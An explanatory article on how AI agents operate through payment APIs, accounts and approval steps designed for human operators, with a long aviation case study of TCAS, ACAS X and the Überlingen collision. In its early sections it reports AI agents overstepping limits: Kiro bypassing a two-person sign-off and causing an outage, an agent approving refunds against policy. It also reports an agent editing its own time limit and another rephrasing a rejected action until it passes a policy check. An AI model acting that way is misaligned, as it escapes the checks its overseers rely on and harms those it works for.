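# AI agents in systems designed for human operators

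## How AI agents act through systems made for people

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps through software tools. In 2026 agents write and deploy code, answer customers, edit records and spend money, often through the same accounts, payment services and approval procedures that employees use. The person or AI agent that issues commands to a system is its operator, and the designers of these systems assumed the operator would be human. A human operator works slowly, tends to pause over a strange instruction, and can lose a job over a bad decision. Designers relied on those facts, usually without writing them down, and any of them may not hold when the operator is an agent.

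### One refund, step by step

A customer asks an online shop for a refund because a parcel arrived broken. The shop has given an agent a standing goal, something like "settle refund requests in line with our policy". The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the case against the policy and sends the refund. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides this process into parts that apply to agents generally. The user supplies a goal, a language model interprets it and draws up a plan, and an "action layer" carries out the plan through tools and outside services. The plan can rest on a wrong interpretation of the goal, and the execution can depart from the plan.

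The policy comes in at the planning step, often only as text. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents by Yao and colleagues, includes a database of orders, tools for reading and changing it, and a document of rules. The rules require the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but the return tool works without it. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that skips the confirmation can still leave the database in exactly the state that the test counts as correct. A shop set up this way relies at this step on an operator who has read the policy and applies it sensibly.

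The agent then needs access to an account, the record under which a service keeps one client's money, data and settings. A credential is whatever a user presents to prove a right to act on that account, such as a password, a card or, for software, a key, which is a long string of characters. The definitions in NIST's *credential*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, tie an identity to something that a particular subscriber or cardholder possesses and controls. A key proves only that whoever presents it has it. According to *Restricted API keys*, part of the payments company Stripe's documentation, any person, agent or system with a shop's secret key can do anything in the shop's account, from issuing refunds to triggering payouts. Stripe relies on the shop to make sure that the right holder is using the key for the right purpose.

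A shop can limit what an API key does by restricting its permissions, which are the actions a system will technically allow an account to perform. On a restricted key, the shop sets access to each kind of record to "none", "read" or "write". Write access to refunds allows a refund whether a customer's claim, such as a broken vase, is true or made up.

The agent uses the key to make the tool call, a request to Stripe's application programming interface (API), which is the set of commands that a service accepts from other programs. The request names the original charge and, for a partial refund, the amount. Stripe's *Create a refund* says that the service returns an error if the charge does not exist, has already been fully refunded, or has less left to refund than the amount requested. Giving a reason is optional, and Stripe's sample response shows a blank reason and the status "succeeded".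 An operator can choose from three reasons, one of which, "fraudulent", also adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists. The documentation offers that value for charges the operator believes were fraudulent, but the service has no way to check that belief. A wrong refund is also hard to recover, because Stripe's *Review payments* warns that a completed refund is permanent, so the shop would have to process a new payment.

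Stripe also applies a rate limit, a cap on how many requests an account may send in a given time. According to Stripe's *Rate limits*, the cap is 100 requests a second for a live account and, unless otherwise noted, 25 a second for any single command. Stripe says the limit is meant to keep the service stable and prevent abuse. It does not stop a shop from repeating a mistaken command unless the requests exceed 25 a second.

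Finally, the service keeps a log of the requests it has received. Stripe's *View API request logs* describes entries that a shop can filter by date, status and command, and by whether the request came through the web dashboard or the programming interface. The shop can also look up the requests made with a particular key. The log does not show why the refund was issued, or whether a person or a model decided on it. *User activity*, from Checkout.com, another payments company, describes a log of dashboard actions that includes the user's role, email address, browser, operating system and IP address. Agents can also work through a browser, logged in to accounts with their users' authorisation. An agent in an employee's session would leave an entry with the employee's email address, and anyone reading the log later would assume the employee had acted.

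### Requirements and operator assumptions

A requirement is a condition that the system checks. An operator assumption is a property of human operators that a system relies on for safety without checking that it holds. The quickest way to tell them apart is to violate one and see whether the request fails. Stripe rejects a request to refund $20 on a charge of $10.99, but it will refund the full $10.99 to a customer whom the shop's policy excludes. Writing the exclusion into a policy document doesn't make it a requirement; it only adds another assumption, that the operator will read and follow the document.

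Not all of these can fairly be called design errors. Checking whether each parcel really arrived broken costs money, and a shop with a few sensible clerks lost little by trusting them. A designer can also turn an assumption into a requirement once it stops looking safe, as Stripe has begun to do. Stripe's *API keys* explains how a shop can tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent. Refunds made with that key then wait, by default, for a reviewer's approval. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, the shop can also write its own rules, such as requiring approval only above a certain amount or only when requests exceed a certain number in a set time. The second of these rules replaces a guess about how fast clerks work with a check. But tagging is up to the shop, an agent with an untagged key can still issue refunds, and an approval prompt introduces a new assumption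 about the reviewer.

Operator assumptions fall into three families: pace, judgment and accountability.

Systems made for people can also rely on operators working slowly enough that somebody notices a problem before it does too much damage. A shop that reviews its refunds every evening assumes that it can absorb the losses from a day's bad ones. A clerk who takes two minutes per refund can issue 240 in an eight-hour day, while a program issuing 25 a second would reach that number in less than ten seconds. A single agent would usually be slower than that because the model needs time to work out each step, but a shop can run many agents at once, and an agent that can write code can issue the refunds in a loop.

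Operators use judgment to decide against some actions that a system allows. Digital Today reported that Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, described a customer-service agent that ignored the company's refund policy and approved refunds on its own. The agent had permission to issue refunds, and the company was relying on it to refuse them when appropriate.

Accountability is the expectation that every account has someone behind it whom others can question, discipline or sue. In November 2026, a panel at a banking conference discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026). With a human shopper, the bank could usually treat the purchase itself as evidence of what the shopper wanted. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal study, argues more generally that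 the legal system was built for human operators, while agents can act in the world without personhood or liability.

Real incidents tend to mix the families. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes. Kiro took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The engineer was answerable for how the access was used, but the agent decided what to do with it.

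### Why scripts seldom exposed the assumptions

Programs have long been the normal users of interfaces like Stripe's, but these interfaces could still rest on assumptions about people because a person had decided in advance what each program would do. Scripts, which carry out those prewritten instructions, are at least as fast as agents, so they broke the assumption about pace but left the other two more or less intact. Stripe's *"rate_limit" error when creating bulk API requests* treats mass refunds as an ordinary background job and advises leaving enough capacity for live charges. Scripts sometimes exceed the limits on pace, as in Stripe's example of a scheduled job that set off the rate limiter by trying to create usage records for thousands of customers at once. But a colleague could read that job's code line by line or test it on simulated payments, and if it did damage, the company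 knew who had written it.

Agents are fast and also choose their own steps. According to Passi and Singh, users delegated actions to earlier tools, but they also delegate discretion to agents, meaning the judgment about which procedure to follow. Their example is the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. The testers had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have looked for a way to shorten the runs. An ordinary script would have stopped with an error.

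*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) notes that an engineer can assure a deterministic agent in advance by examining every pairing of a state with an action. That method fails for agents built on generative models, because a small change in the input can produce a large change in behaviour. The paper also describes a problem specific to agents, which feed their own output back in as input. An agent may correctly reject a forbidden action, then rephrase essentially the same action several times until one version gets past the policy.

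An AI agent may well apply a shop's refund policy more evenly than a tired employee. But the shop's safeguards were developed around the mistakes employees make, and they may not catch an agent's mistakes as well. Some evidence suggests that an agent's surroundings matter as much as the model. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 both where a person took part in each contribution and where the agent took the lead. The form of the failure changed with more autonomy, including how far the harm spread and whether anyone could undo it. Their cases come from public incident repositories that rely on media reports, so they show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

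### How widely agents act in late 2026

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), based on the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year before. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent. AI use appears much less widespread across the economy as a whole. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used AI of any kind from December 2025 to May 2026.

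Customer refunds are a convenient example but probably not a typical one. About half of the tool calls that Anthropic's models make through its public interface are for software engineering, while customer service, sales and finance account for a few per cent each, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls*. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August a majority of respondents (56 per cent, down from 75 per cent in July) let some software changes go into production with automated checks but no human review, or were building towards that within a year. Such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect who happened to answer.

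### Aviation as a precedent

Aviation has already faced a version of this problem. Since the early 1990s, airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of ground control and issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS was added to a system built around human controllers instructing human pilots. In 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

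Aviation has been unusually well documented since then. Investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents, the rules on whom a pilot must obey are public, and researchers have measured how often pilots comply. Software has little comparable documentation. Wang and colleagues complain that incident records seldom describe the interaction between person and agent, where the failures occur.

The lessons from TCAS may not carry over to AI agents. TCAS tells a pilot what to do, whereas an AI agent carries out the action itself. TCAS also has one fixed function, and its users are trained professionals. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about older research on supervising automation, which dealt with trained operators of fixed-function machines and not with ordinary users who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language. Bellay and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose a counterpart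 in AI agents for each of twelve standard causes of human error. Fatigue, for instance, becomes a task that needs more context than the model can process. They offer this as a direction for research, though, and leave open which human safety practices would work on agents. A rule may work on pilots partly because they could lose their licence or be hurt in a crash, and an AI agent faces neither risk.

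## What the collision-avoidance system assumes about its pilot

TCAS depends on an assumption about its operator, which its designers, unusually, wrote down. A pilot normally has to fly the manoeuvre that TCAS orders, so its calculations need figures for how soon and how sharply the pilot will act. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, warns in its booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) that adequate separation depends on the pilot responding as the designers assumed. The figures are public, so anyone can work out how much of the protection depends on them.

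### From a radio reply to an order

Aircraft carry transponders, radios that reply automatically to queries, so that ground radar can identify them and read their altitude. TCAS sends its own queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, up to once a second. The delay before a reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the reply usually includes that aircraft's altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. An aircraft that replies without its altitude can set off a warning, but never a resolution advisory (RA), which is an order to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

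Resolution advisories (RAs) are always vertical. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain that airliners generally manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally, and that a vertical manoeuvre keeps them on their planned route.

From successive replies, the TCAS unit calculates how fast the gap is closing. It then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are at their closest, a quantity known as tau:

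tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, so tau is 48 seconds when they are 12 nautical miles apart and 35 seconds at 8.75 miles. The formula works badly when one aircraft slowly overtakes another, because at a closing speed of 60 knots, tau would not fall to 35 seconds until the aircraft were about 0.6 miles apart. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, which for an RA above 20,000 feet is 1.1 nautical miles.

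The aircraft must also be close in altitude, or about to be. For an RA at most cruising altitudes, "close" means within 700 feet, so two aircraft flying level the usual 1,000 feet apart do not trigger one.

Above 20,000 feet, the system issues a traffic advisory when tau falls below 48 seconds. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the intruder's symbol turns amber. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the Überlingen collision, the crew should look for the other aircraft and prepare for an RA, but should not manoeuvre yet. The display is too imprecise to guide a manoeuvre, and the other crew would not be coordinating with them. If tau falls below 35 seconds, the system issues the RA.

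Choosing an RA takes two steps, which Katz and colleagues illustrate with a simplified case in which the aircraft need at least 400 feet of vertical separation. The logic first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks the descent because it leaves more vertical distance at the closest point. It then compares four downward orders: limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or descend at 2,500. Descending at 1,500 is the mildest order that achieves 400 feet, so the pilot hears "Descend, descend". The real logic has many more rules, including one that avoids sending an aircraft through the intruder's altitude if the opposite direction gives enough separation.

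Picking the mildest sufficient order keeps the aircraft near the altitude the controller assigned. Designers also allowed for what pilots were probably about to do. When one aircraft is climbing towards another that is descending, both crews may well be planning to level off at neighbouring altitudes. Earlier versions of TCAS could order the descending pilot to climb, and the FAA booklet reports that pilots did not follow most such orders. Since Version 7.0, if the aircraft are still well apart, TCAS first issues an order that only limits vertical speed. It strengthens the order if the crew does not respond or either aircraft accelerates towards the other.

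### The pilot in the calculation

Every projection assumes that the pilot starts to manoeuvre within five seconds of the RA and accelerates vertically at 0.25g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If TCAS later strengthens or reverses the RA, the pilot is assumed to respond within 2.5 seconds and accelerate at 0.35g.

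TCAS times its advisories to suit these figures, according to *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017). The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, uses matching figures in its Standard Pilot Model for simulations. A safety test can therefore use the same idealised pilot as the logic it is testing, and such a test cannot show whether that pilot is realistic.

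The manoeuvre is fairly gentle. The pilot disconnects the autopilot, changes the aircraft's pitch by about two degrees at Mach 0.80, and then adjusts it until the vertical speed needle sits in the green part of the display. Five seconds is enough for a trained pilot to do this on hearing the resolution advisory (RA), but it leaves little time to discuss the RA with a colleague or query it with a controller. The FAA lets crews decline an RA if following it would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft well enough to be sure of staying clear. Crews that decline become responsible for separation.

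The following calculation applies the model to two aircraft flying level at the same altitude above 20,000 feet, with 35 seconds left:

- For the first 5 seconds, neither aircraft changes altitude.
- An acceleration of 0.25g is about 8 feet per second per second, and 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. Reaching that speed takes about 3.1 seconds, during which the aircraft moves 39 feet.
- In the remaining 26.9 seconds, at 25 feet per second, it moves another 672 feet.

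Each aircraft therefore moves about 710 feet. If both pilots follow their RAs, one climbing and the other descending, the aircraft pass about 1,420 feet apart. If one pilot ignores the RA and stays level, they still pass about 710 feet apart, which is more than TCAS's 600-foot target at most cruising altitudes. But if one pilot does the opposite of the RA, so that both aircraft descend in the same way, the gap stays near zero.

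A late response matters less than a wrong one. Each extra second of delay reduces vertical separation by 25 feet, so if only one pilot complies, that pilot could react about four and a half seconds late and still get 600 feet. The margin varies with altitude, so the last column of the table repeats this calculation for each altitude band. The thresholds in the table come from the FAA booklet.

| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds) | RA (seconds) | Separation sought (feet) | Movement of one complying aircraft (feet, calculated) |
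|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 | 211 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 300 | 336 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 350 | 461 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 400 | 586 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 600 | 711 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 700 | 711 |

In the lowest band, the five-second delay uses a third of the available time, and one aircraft alone cannot reach the target separation. Above 42,000 feet it can, but with less than half a second to spare. Designers could have given pilots more time by issuing resolution advisories (RAs) earlier, but according to the FAA booklet, longer thresholds tend to produce more unnecessary alerts.

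### How two aircraft coordinate

Avoiding a collision is harder when both aircraft manoeuvre, because they may dodge in the same direction. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, developers focused on systems that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. According to the FAA booklet, those designs proved impractical partly because complementary manoeuvres require a reliable communications link between the two aircraft.

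TCAS units coordinate over a data link in the transponders. When a unit selects a climb for its own aircraft, it sends the other unit a message that amounts to "do not climb", or "do not descend" if it selects a descent. The receiving unit must then choose an order in the permitted direction, but it sets the strength of that order independently. The units repeat their messages every second while the resolution advisory lasts.

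Every transponder of this type has its own numerical address. Katz and colleagues describe the aircraft with the lower address as the leader, which chooses first, and the other as the follower. The address has a narrower role in the FAA booklet. In most encounters, one unit detects the threat slightly before the other and chooses the direction. If both detect the threat at the same moment and select the same direction, the unit with the higher address reverses its choice. This is a precedence rule, which determines in advance which of two conflicting instructions must be followed. The address doesn't indicate which aircraft is better placed to climb, but that hardly matters, since the rule only has to give both units the same answer without further communication.

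TCAS does not take account of what a ground controller has told either crew. According to the FAA's account of the Überlingen collision, the designers expected pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) without clearance from air traffic control, and to report it once their workload allowed. Newer versions of TCAS also broadcast the RA to receivers on the ground, but the controller has no control over it. The design also lets a ground station reduce a unit's sensitivity, but pilots, controllers and the FAA had not agreed on the use of this feature when the FAA published its booklet.

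Katz and colleagues describe collision avoidance as the last of three layers. The first is airspace design and flight planning, and the second is keeping aircraft apart, which is mainly the controllers' job. Leaving the controller out of the last layer made sense because its purpose is to catch errors in the earlier ones. If a controller's mistake had put two aircraft on a collision course, a system that deferred to the controller might repeat it. But this independence means that a pilot can receive uncoordinated instructions from the controller and the system. The data link makes the two RAs compatible, but the aircraft separate as planned only if both crews follow them.

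### What the risk figures presuppose

Katz and colleagues cite a 2009 simulation study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which estimated that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 if both carry it and respond to their resolution advisories.

Studies like this usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The risk ratio is the probability of such an event with the system divided by the probability without it. A factor of 8 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.13 and a factor of 62 to about 0.016. The ratio is a net figure, because TCAS also causes some near-collisions. The FAA booklet notes this, and puts the total with TCAS at less than a tenth of the number without it. It also says that the protection depends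 on the intruder reporting its altitude accurately and not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the RA.

The larger factor presupposes that both pilots respond, although radar studies show that real pilots often do not. Londner and Moss tested how much this matters by simulating almost four million dangerous encounters with four different assumptions about response:

- Every pilot responds to every RA.
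- Pilots respond with a probability of 86 per cent in every encounter.
- Pilots respond with a probability of 66 per cent when the first order to change vertical speed is a climb or a descent, and always respond otherwise.
- Pilots respond to those climbs and descents with a probability that depends on the encounter, still averaging 66 per cent, and always respond otherwise.

The modelled risk rose with each step down the list. The last increase occurred even though the average response stayed the same. Londner and Moss explain that pilots tended to be less likely to respond in the encounters where a collision was more likely without TCAS. Using an average therefore overestimates how often pilots respond in the encounters where responding would help most.

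Even the most detailed version generously assumed a perfect response in about 80 per cent of encounters, weighted by how often each kind occurs, and that the pilots who responded did so with the standard delay and acceleration. The factor of 62 is therefore best read as an estimate of what TCAS could achieve with cooperative pilots, not a prediction of how much it reduces collisions in service.

Londner and Moss also point out that a poor model of the pilot can lead to poor advice. A system might choose a descent because it gives slightly more separation under the standard model, even though pilots in that situation are more likely to obey a climb. The climb would then be safer, but a system that assumes pilots are equally likely to obey either order cannot take this into account.

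### ACAS X and the uncertain pilot

The FAA began supporting a successor, ACAS X, around 2010. By then TCAS had become hard to modify because it consists of many if-then rules, and changing one can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. It also produced many unnecessary alerts. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data in which 51 per cent of RAs occurred when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Katz and colleagues add that the logic can produce bad results when people behave very differently from its assumptions, and name this as a factor in the Überlingen collision.

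ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers that its developers calculate in advance. They first model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which represents a series of decisions with uncertain results. In the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, five variables describe the situation: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose safe horizontal separation. The possible actions are issuing one of the available RAs or doing nothing. The model assigns a very large penalty to a collision and a smaller one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA.

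The model also needs the probability that each action will lead to each possible next situation, which depends partly on how quickly the pilot responds. TCAS assumes a fixed five-second delay. ACAS X instead uses a geometric distribution, in which a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting in each new second. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 20 per cent. The average delay would still be five seconds, but about 11 per cent of pilots would not have responded after ten seconds. TCAS does not account for these pilots. With a distribution, an order that works only if the pilot reacts at once scores worse than one that still works if the pilot reacts slowly.

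Dynamic programming then finds the best action for every situation by working backwards in time. The calculation begins at the moment of a possible collision, where the penalties are known, and moves to the situations one step earlier. The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here R is the immediate penalty (a negative number), P is the probability of moving to the next situation s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. The sum covers every possible next situation. The computer fills in the table one time step at a time, working backward. Because V assumes the best choice at each later step, the plan allows for changing the order given to the pilot if the encounter develops badly.

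In flight, ACAS X looks up the value of each action in the table. Its sensors cannot determine the exact situation, so it averages each action's values over the situations it might be in, weighted by their probability, and picks the action with the best average. The advice can look strange. If two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude with some time left, the best action may be to wait until it is clearer which will end up higher. If a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it, the table's best action is to issue no advisory.

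An EU regulation of February 2025 lets aeroplanes that must carry a collision-avoidance system use either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS. Both systems will be in use for years, so ACAS X coordinates with other aircraft the same way TCAS does. ACAS X heavily penalises any action that conflicts with a "do not climb" or "do not descend" message.

ACAS X still makes an assumption about its pilot, though a more forgiving one. Londner and Moss noted in 2017 that even the pilot models with a random delay treated all encounters alike, which their results suggest is a mistake. The distribution that Katz and colleagues describe also covers only when a pilot begins to respond, so it doesn't account for a crew that descends on a controller's instruction after a resolution advisory to climb. ACAS X can detect the descent and revise its advisory, but that helps only if the crew follows the new one.

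## Two cases in which the advisory and the controller disagreed

Over Japan in January 2001 and over Germany in July 2002, one crew followed its resolution advisory (RA) while the other obeyed a controller who had ordered the opposite of what its own RA said to do. The aircraft over Japan narrowly missed each other, but those over Germany collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard.

### Japan Airlines flights 907 and 958

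On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft were converging, and a busy trainee controller meant to tell flight 958, a DC-10, to descend. The trainee instead gave the number of flight 907, a Boeing 747, and its crew began to descend. TCAS then ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. According to Fullbrook (2002) in the trade magazine Flight International, the 747's crew continued the descent the controller had ordered. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending.

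The DC-10's pilot saw what was happening and pulled up, and the 747's crew pushed into a steeper dive. About 100 people on the 747 were hurt. Fullbrook puts the distance between the aircraft at 10 metres, while other accounts give about 135.

The Japanese investigators blamed confusion among the controllers, the conflict between the two orders, and incomplete pilot training. The controllers' conflict alert had also failed to warn them, because it could not account for turning aircraft. Japan Airlines changed its procedures so that an RA took precedence over a controller's instruction. This change covered only its own crews, and two aircraft on a collision course often belong to different airlines, so the investigators wanted the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to set the same rule worldwide. The second case occurred before they had met with ICAO officials to press for it.

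### The control room in Zurich

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M of the Russian carrier Bashkirian Airlines was flying west towards Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. More than 40 of them were schoolchildren, according to Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*. A DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles over southern Germany. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, managed that airspace from Zurich.

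According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC. Skyguide's managers had tolerated this practice for years. The remaining controller was doing several people's jobs while technicians reorganised the computer systems.

Their work switched the radar to a fallback mode, which had no visual conflict alert. The alert would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision, but he did not know it was off. Neither controller had read the notices about the work, which did not explain that the alert would be unavailable anyway. Two colleagues in the room might have helped, but nobody had told him why they were there.

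The technicians had also disconnected the main telephone lines. When a delayed Airbus needed guidance into the airport at Friedrichshafen, the controller tried seven times to phone the airport on the faulty backup system. He was handling the Airbus from a second workstation, with a different radio frequency and radar scale. The Tupolev's crew had first called him at 21:30:11 and reported their altitude. The Tupolev and the Boeing were then about 64 nautical miles apart, and he could have separated them with one routine instruction, but he did not notice that they were at the same altitude.

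Controllers at a neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, Germany, did notice. Their conflict alert went off at 21:33:24, and they tried eleven times to phone Zurich, starting at 21:33:36. The BFU calculated that the Zurich controller needed to order a normal descent by 21:33:49 to keep the aircraft properly separated. Karlsruhe's first call, 13 seconds before that deadline, did not get through.

Karlsruhe could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency. But its controllers had to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own airspace, and they could not reach him. The rule was based on the assumption that an operator in Zurich would be able to answer. The BFU still thought Karlsruhe was right not to broadcast, because a warning would have confused everyone and the crews may not have been listening on that frequency. Zurich's main telephone system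 came back at 21:34:37. Three more calls from Karlsruhe then got through, but the controller did not answer because he was busy and nobody had told him that the system was working again.

### The last 50 seconds

The timeline below combines the BFU's main account with its appendices, which begin with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32.

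| Seconds left | Event | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Both TCAS units issue a traffic advisory. The aircraft are 9.9 nautical miles apart. | The controller |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. | The Boeing's copilot, who is away from his headset |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilots have just started down. | The controller, who hears neither RA. Each crew hears only its own. |
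| 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich. | Everyone in the control room |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev crew then acknowledge it. | The controller, who is unaware that the Boeing is also descending |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. | The Tupolev crew and the controller |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is ahead to their right at 36,000 feet. It is ahead to their left and already lower. | The controller |
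| 13 | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio. | The controller, whom the Airbus is calling on the other frequency |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. | The Boeing crew and the controller |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. | The controller, who returns to find the Tupolev's radar signal gone |

Five men sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying from the left seat. The instructor supervising him sat on the right and, in the BFU's view, was in charge of the aircraft. Behind them were a navigator, a flight engineer and a copilot with no duties on this flight. The crew had been discussing the Boeing's symbol on the TCAS display for more than a minute and a half. They could see the Boeing was at their altitude, and by the time of the traffic advisory they were probably expecting to have to avoid it.

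The controller's order to descend came seven seconds before the TCAS advisory to climb and appeared to decide the crew's response. The instructor said "Descend!" before the controller had finished speaking, and the pilot was already pushing the control column forward when the advisory came.

"It says climb," the copilot said. "He is guiding us down," the instructor replied, meaning the controller. "Descend?" the copilot asked. About six seconds after the RA, the commander pulled the control column back, and for a few seconds the descent stopped getting steeper. He may have been responding to the RA, but the BFU thought he was adjusting the rate of descent. The discussion ended when the controller gave his second order. In the last few seconds, the copilot pointed out again that TCAS was ordering a climb, but none of the others took it up.

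The instructor may not have known that TCAS units coordinate their orders and that the Boeing was therefore probably descending too. A pilot who did not know this could easily mistake the RA for a second opinion on a problem that a controller with radar had already solved. The BFU offered this as one possible explanation. It also suggested that he trusted controllers highly, or doubted that an RA entitled him to depart from their instructions, but it could not determine which explanation applied.

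The Boeing's commander was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He disconnected the autopilot within about two seconds of the RA and was descending at 1,500 feet per minute some ten seconds later. Both aircraft were on the same frequency, so he could have heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. But his own RA sounded during the last second of that message, and it probably took all his attention. To see the danger, he would have had to realise that the controller was talking to the aircraft he was descending to avoid, and that its crew would ignore their own RA.

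The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent. The commander was flying alone for the first part of that time, and then the controller and the Tupolev crew were using the frequency. Both Boeing pilots began the report at the same time, which made its start unintelligible.

The controller had seen the Tupolev begin to descend, believed he had solved the problem, and turned back to the Airbus. Closer attention might not have helped much by then, because his radar picture updated every 12 seconds and the Boeing's descent did not show clearly until eight seconds before the collision. TCAS units could report an RA to the ground automatically, but no one had activated the link. Under ICAO's procedures, controllers were not to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported an RA, so the rule had no effect until a pilot found time to make that report.

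TCAS did not prevent the collision either. The version on board could reverse an RA, but only if the aircraft that would now have to climb was more than 100 feet above the other. Both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, so they never reached that separation. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, suggested that a modification developed before the accident would have changed the Boeing's RA to a climb, and that this would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

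### What the manuals told each crew

The maker of both TCAS units described the system in its pilots' guide as "a backup to the ATC (Air Traffic Control) system". A backup can be something that acts only when the main system fails, or a safeguard that acts even while the main system is working. The designers of TCAS intended something like the second. Elsewhere in the guide, the maker told pilots that they must follow an RA that conflicts with a controller's clearance, unless they invoked their emergency authority. A reader who took "backup" in the first sense could find the two passages hard to reconcile.

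The Tupolev's manual had a more serious form of the same problem. One chapter described following air traffic control correctly as among the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Another passage prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an RA. A table of responses to the "climb, climb" order was headed "Recommendation to the crew". The manual had a precedence rule for conflicts between TCAS and the ground proximity warning, which took priority, but none for conflicts between TCAS and a controller.

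The Boeing operator's manual was clearer. Crews had to respond immediately to an RA and were never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They could disregard an RA only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were certain they did not need to change course. According to the FAA, the investigators regarded the American guidance behind this manual as clear and unambiguous.

Neither airline could have found a consistent answer in ICAO's rules. In its flight procedures, ICAO left pilots free to use "their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict, but in a technical annex it warned that manoeuvres opposite to an RA "must be avoided". The BFU thought the warning was clear but in the wrong document, since that annex dealt mainly with equipment specifications.

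In a 1998 leaflet, Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities advised pilots to follow the RA if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. But the leaflet had no legal force for airlines from Russia or Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, so two crews flying over Germany could be following different rules.

The two crews' training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to RAs in a simulator, although the exercises never included a controller giving the opposite order. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS theory course and practised on the ground aboard an aircraft, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS. Russia did not require the system on domestic flights. In the first half of 2002 the commander had made 12 international flights with TCAS and the instructor four, and the airline reported that neither had experienced a TCAS event.

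### Crew error or a missing rule

The BFU gave two immediate causes. Air traffic control did not notice the approaching loss of separation in time, and ordered the Tupolev to descend when it could no longer ensure the required distance. The Tupolev's crew then continued that descent against their RA. The BFU also gave three systemic causes:

- The rules on TCAS from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete, inconsistent and partly contradictory.
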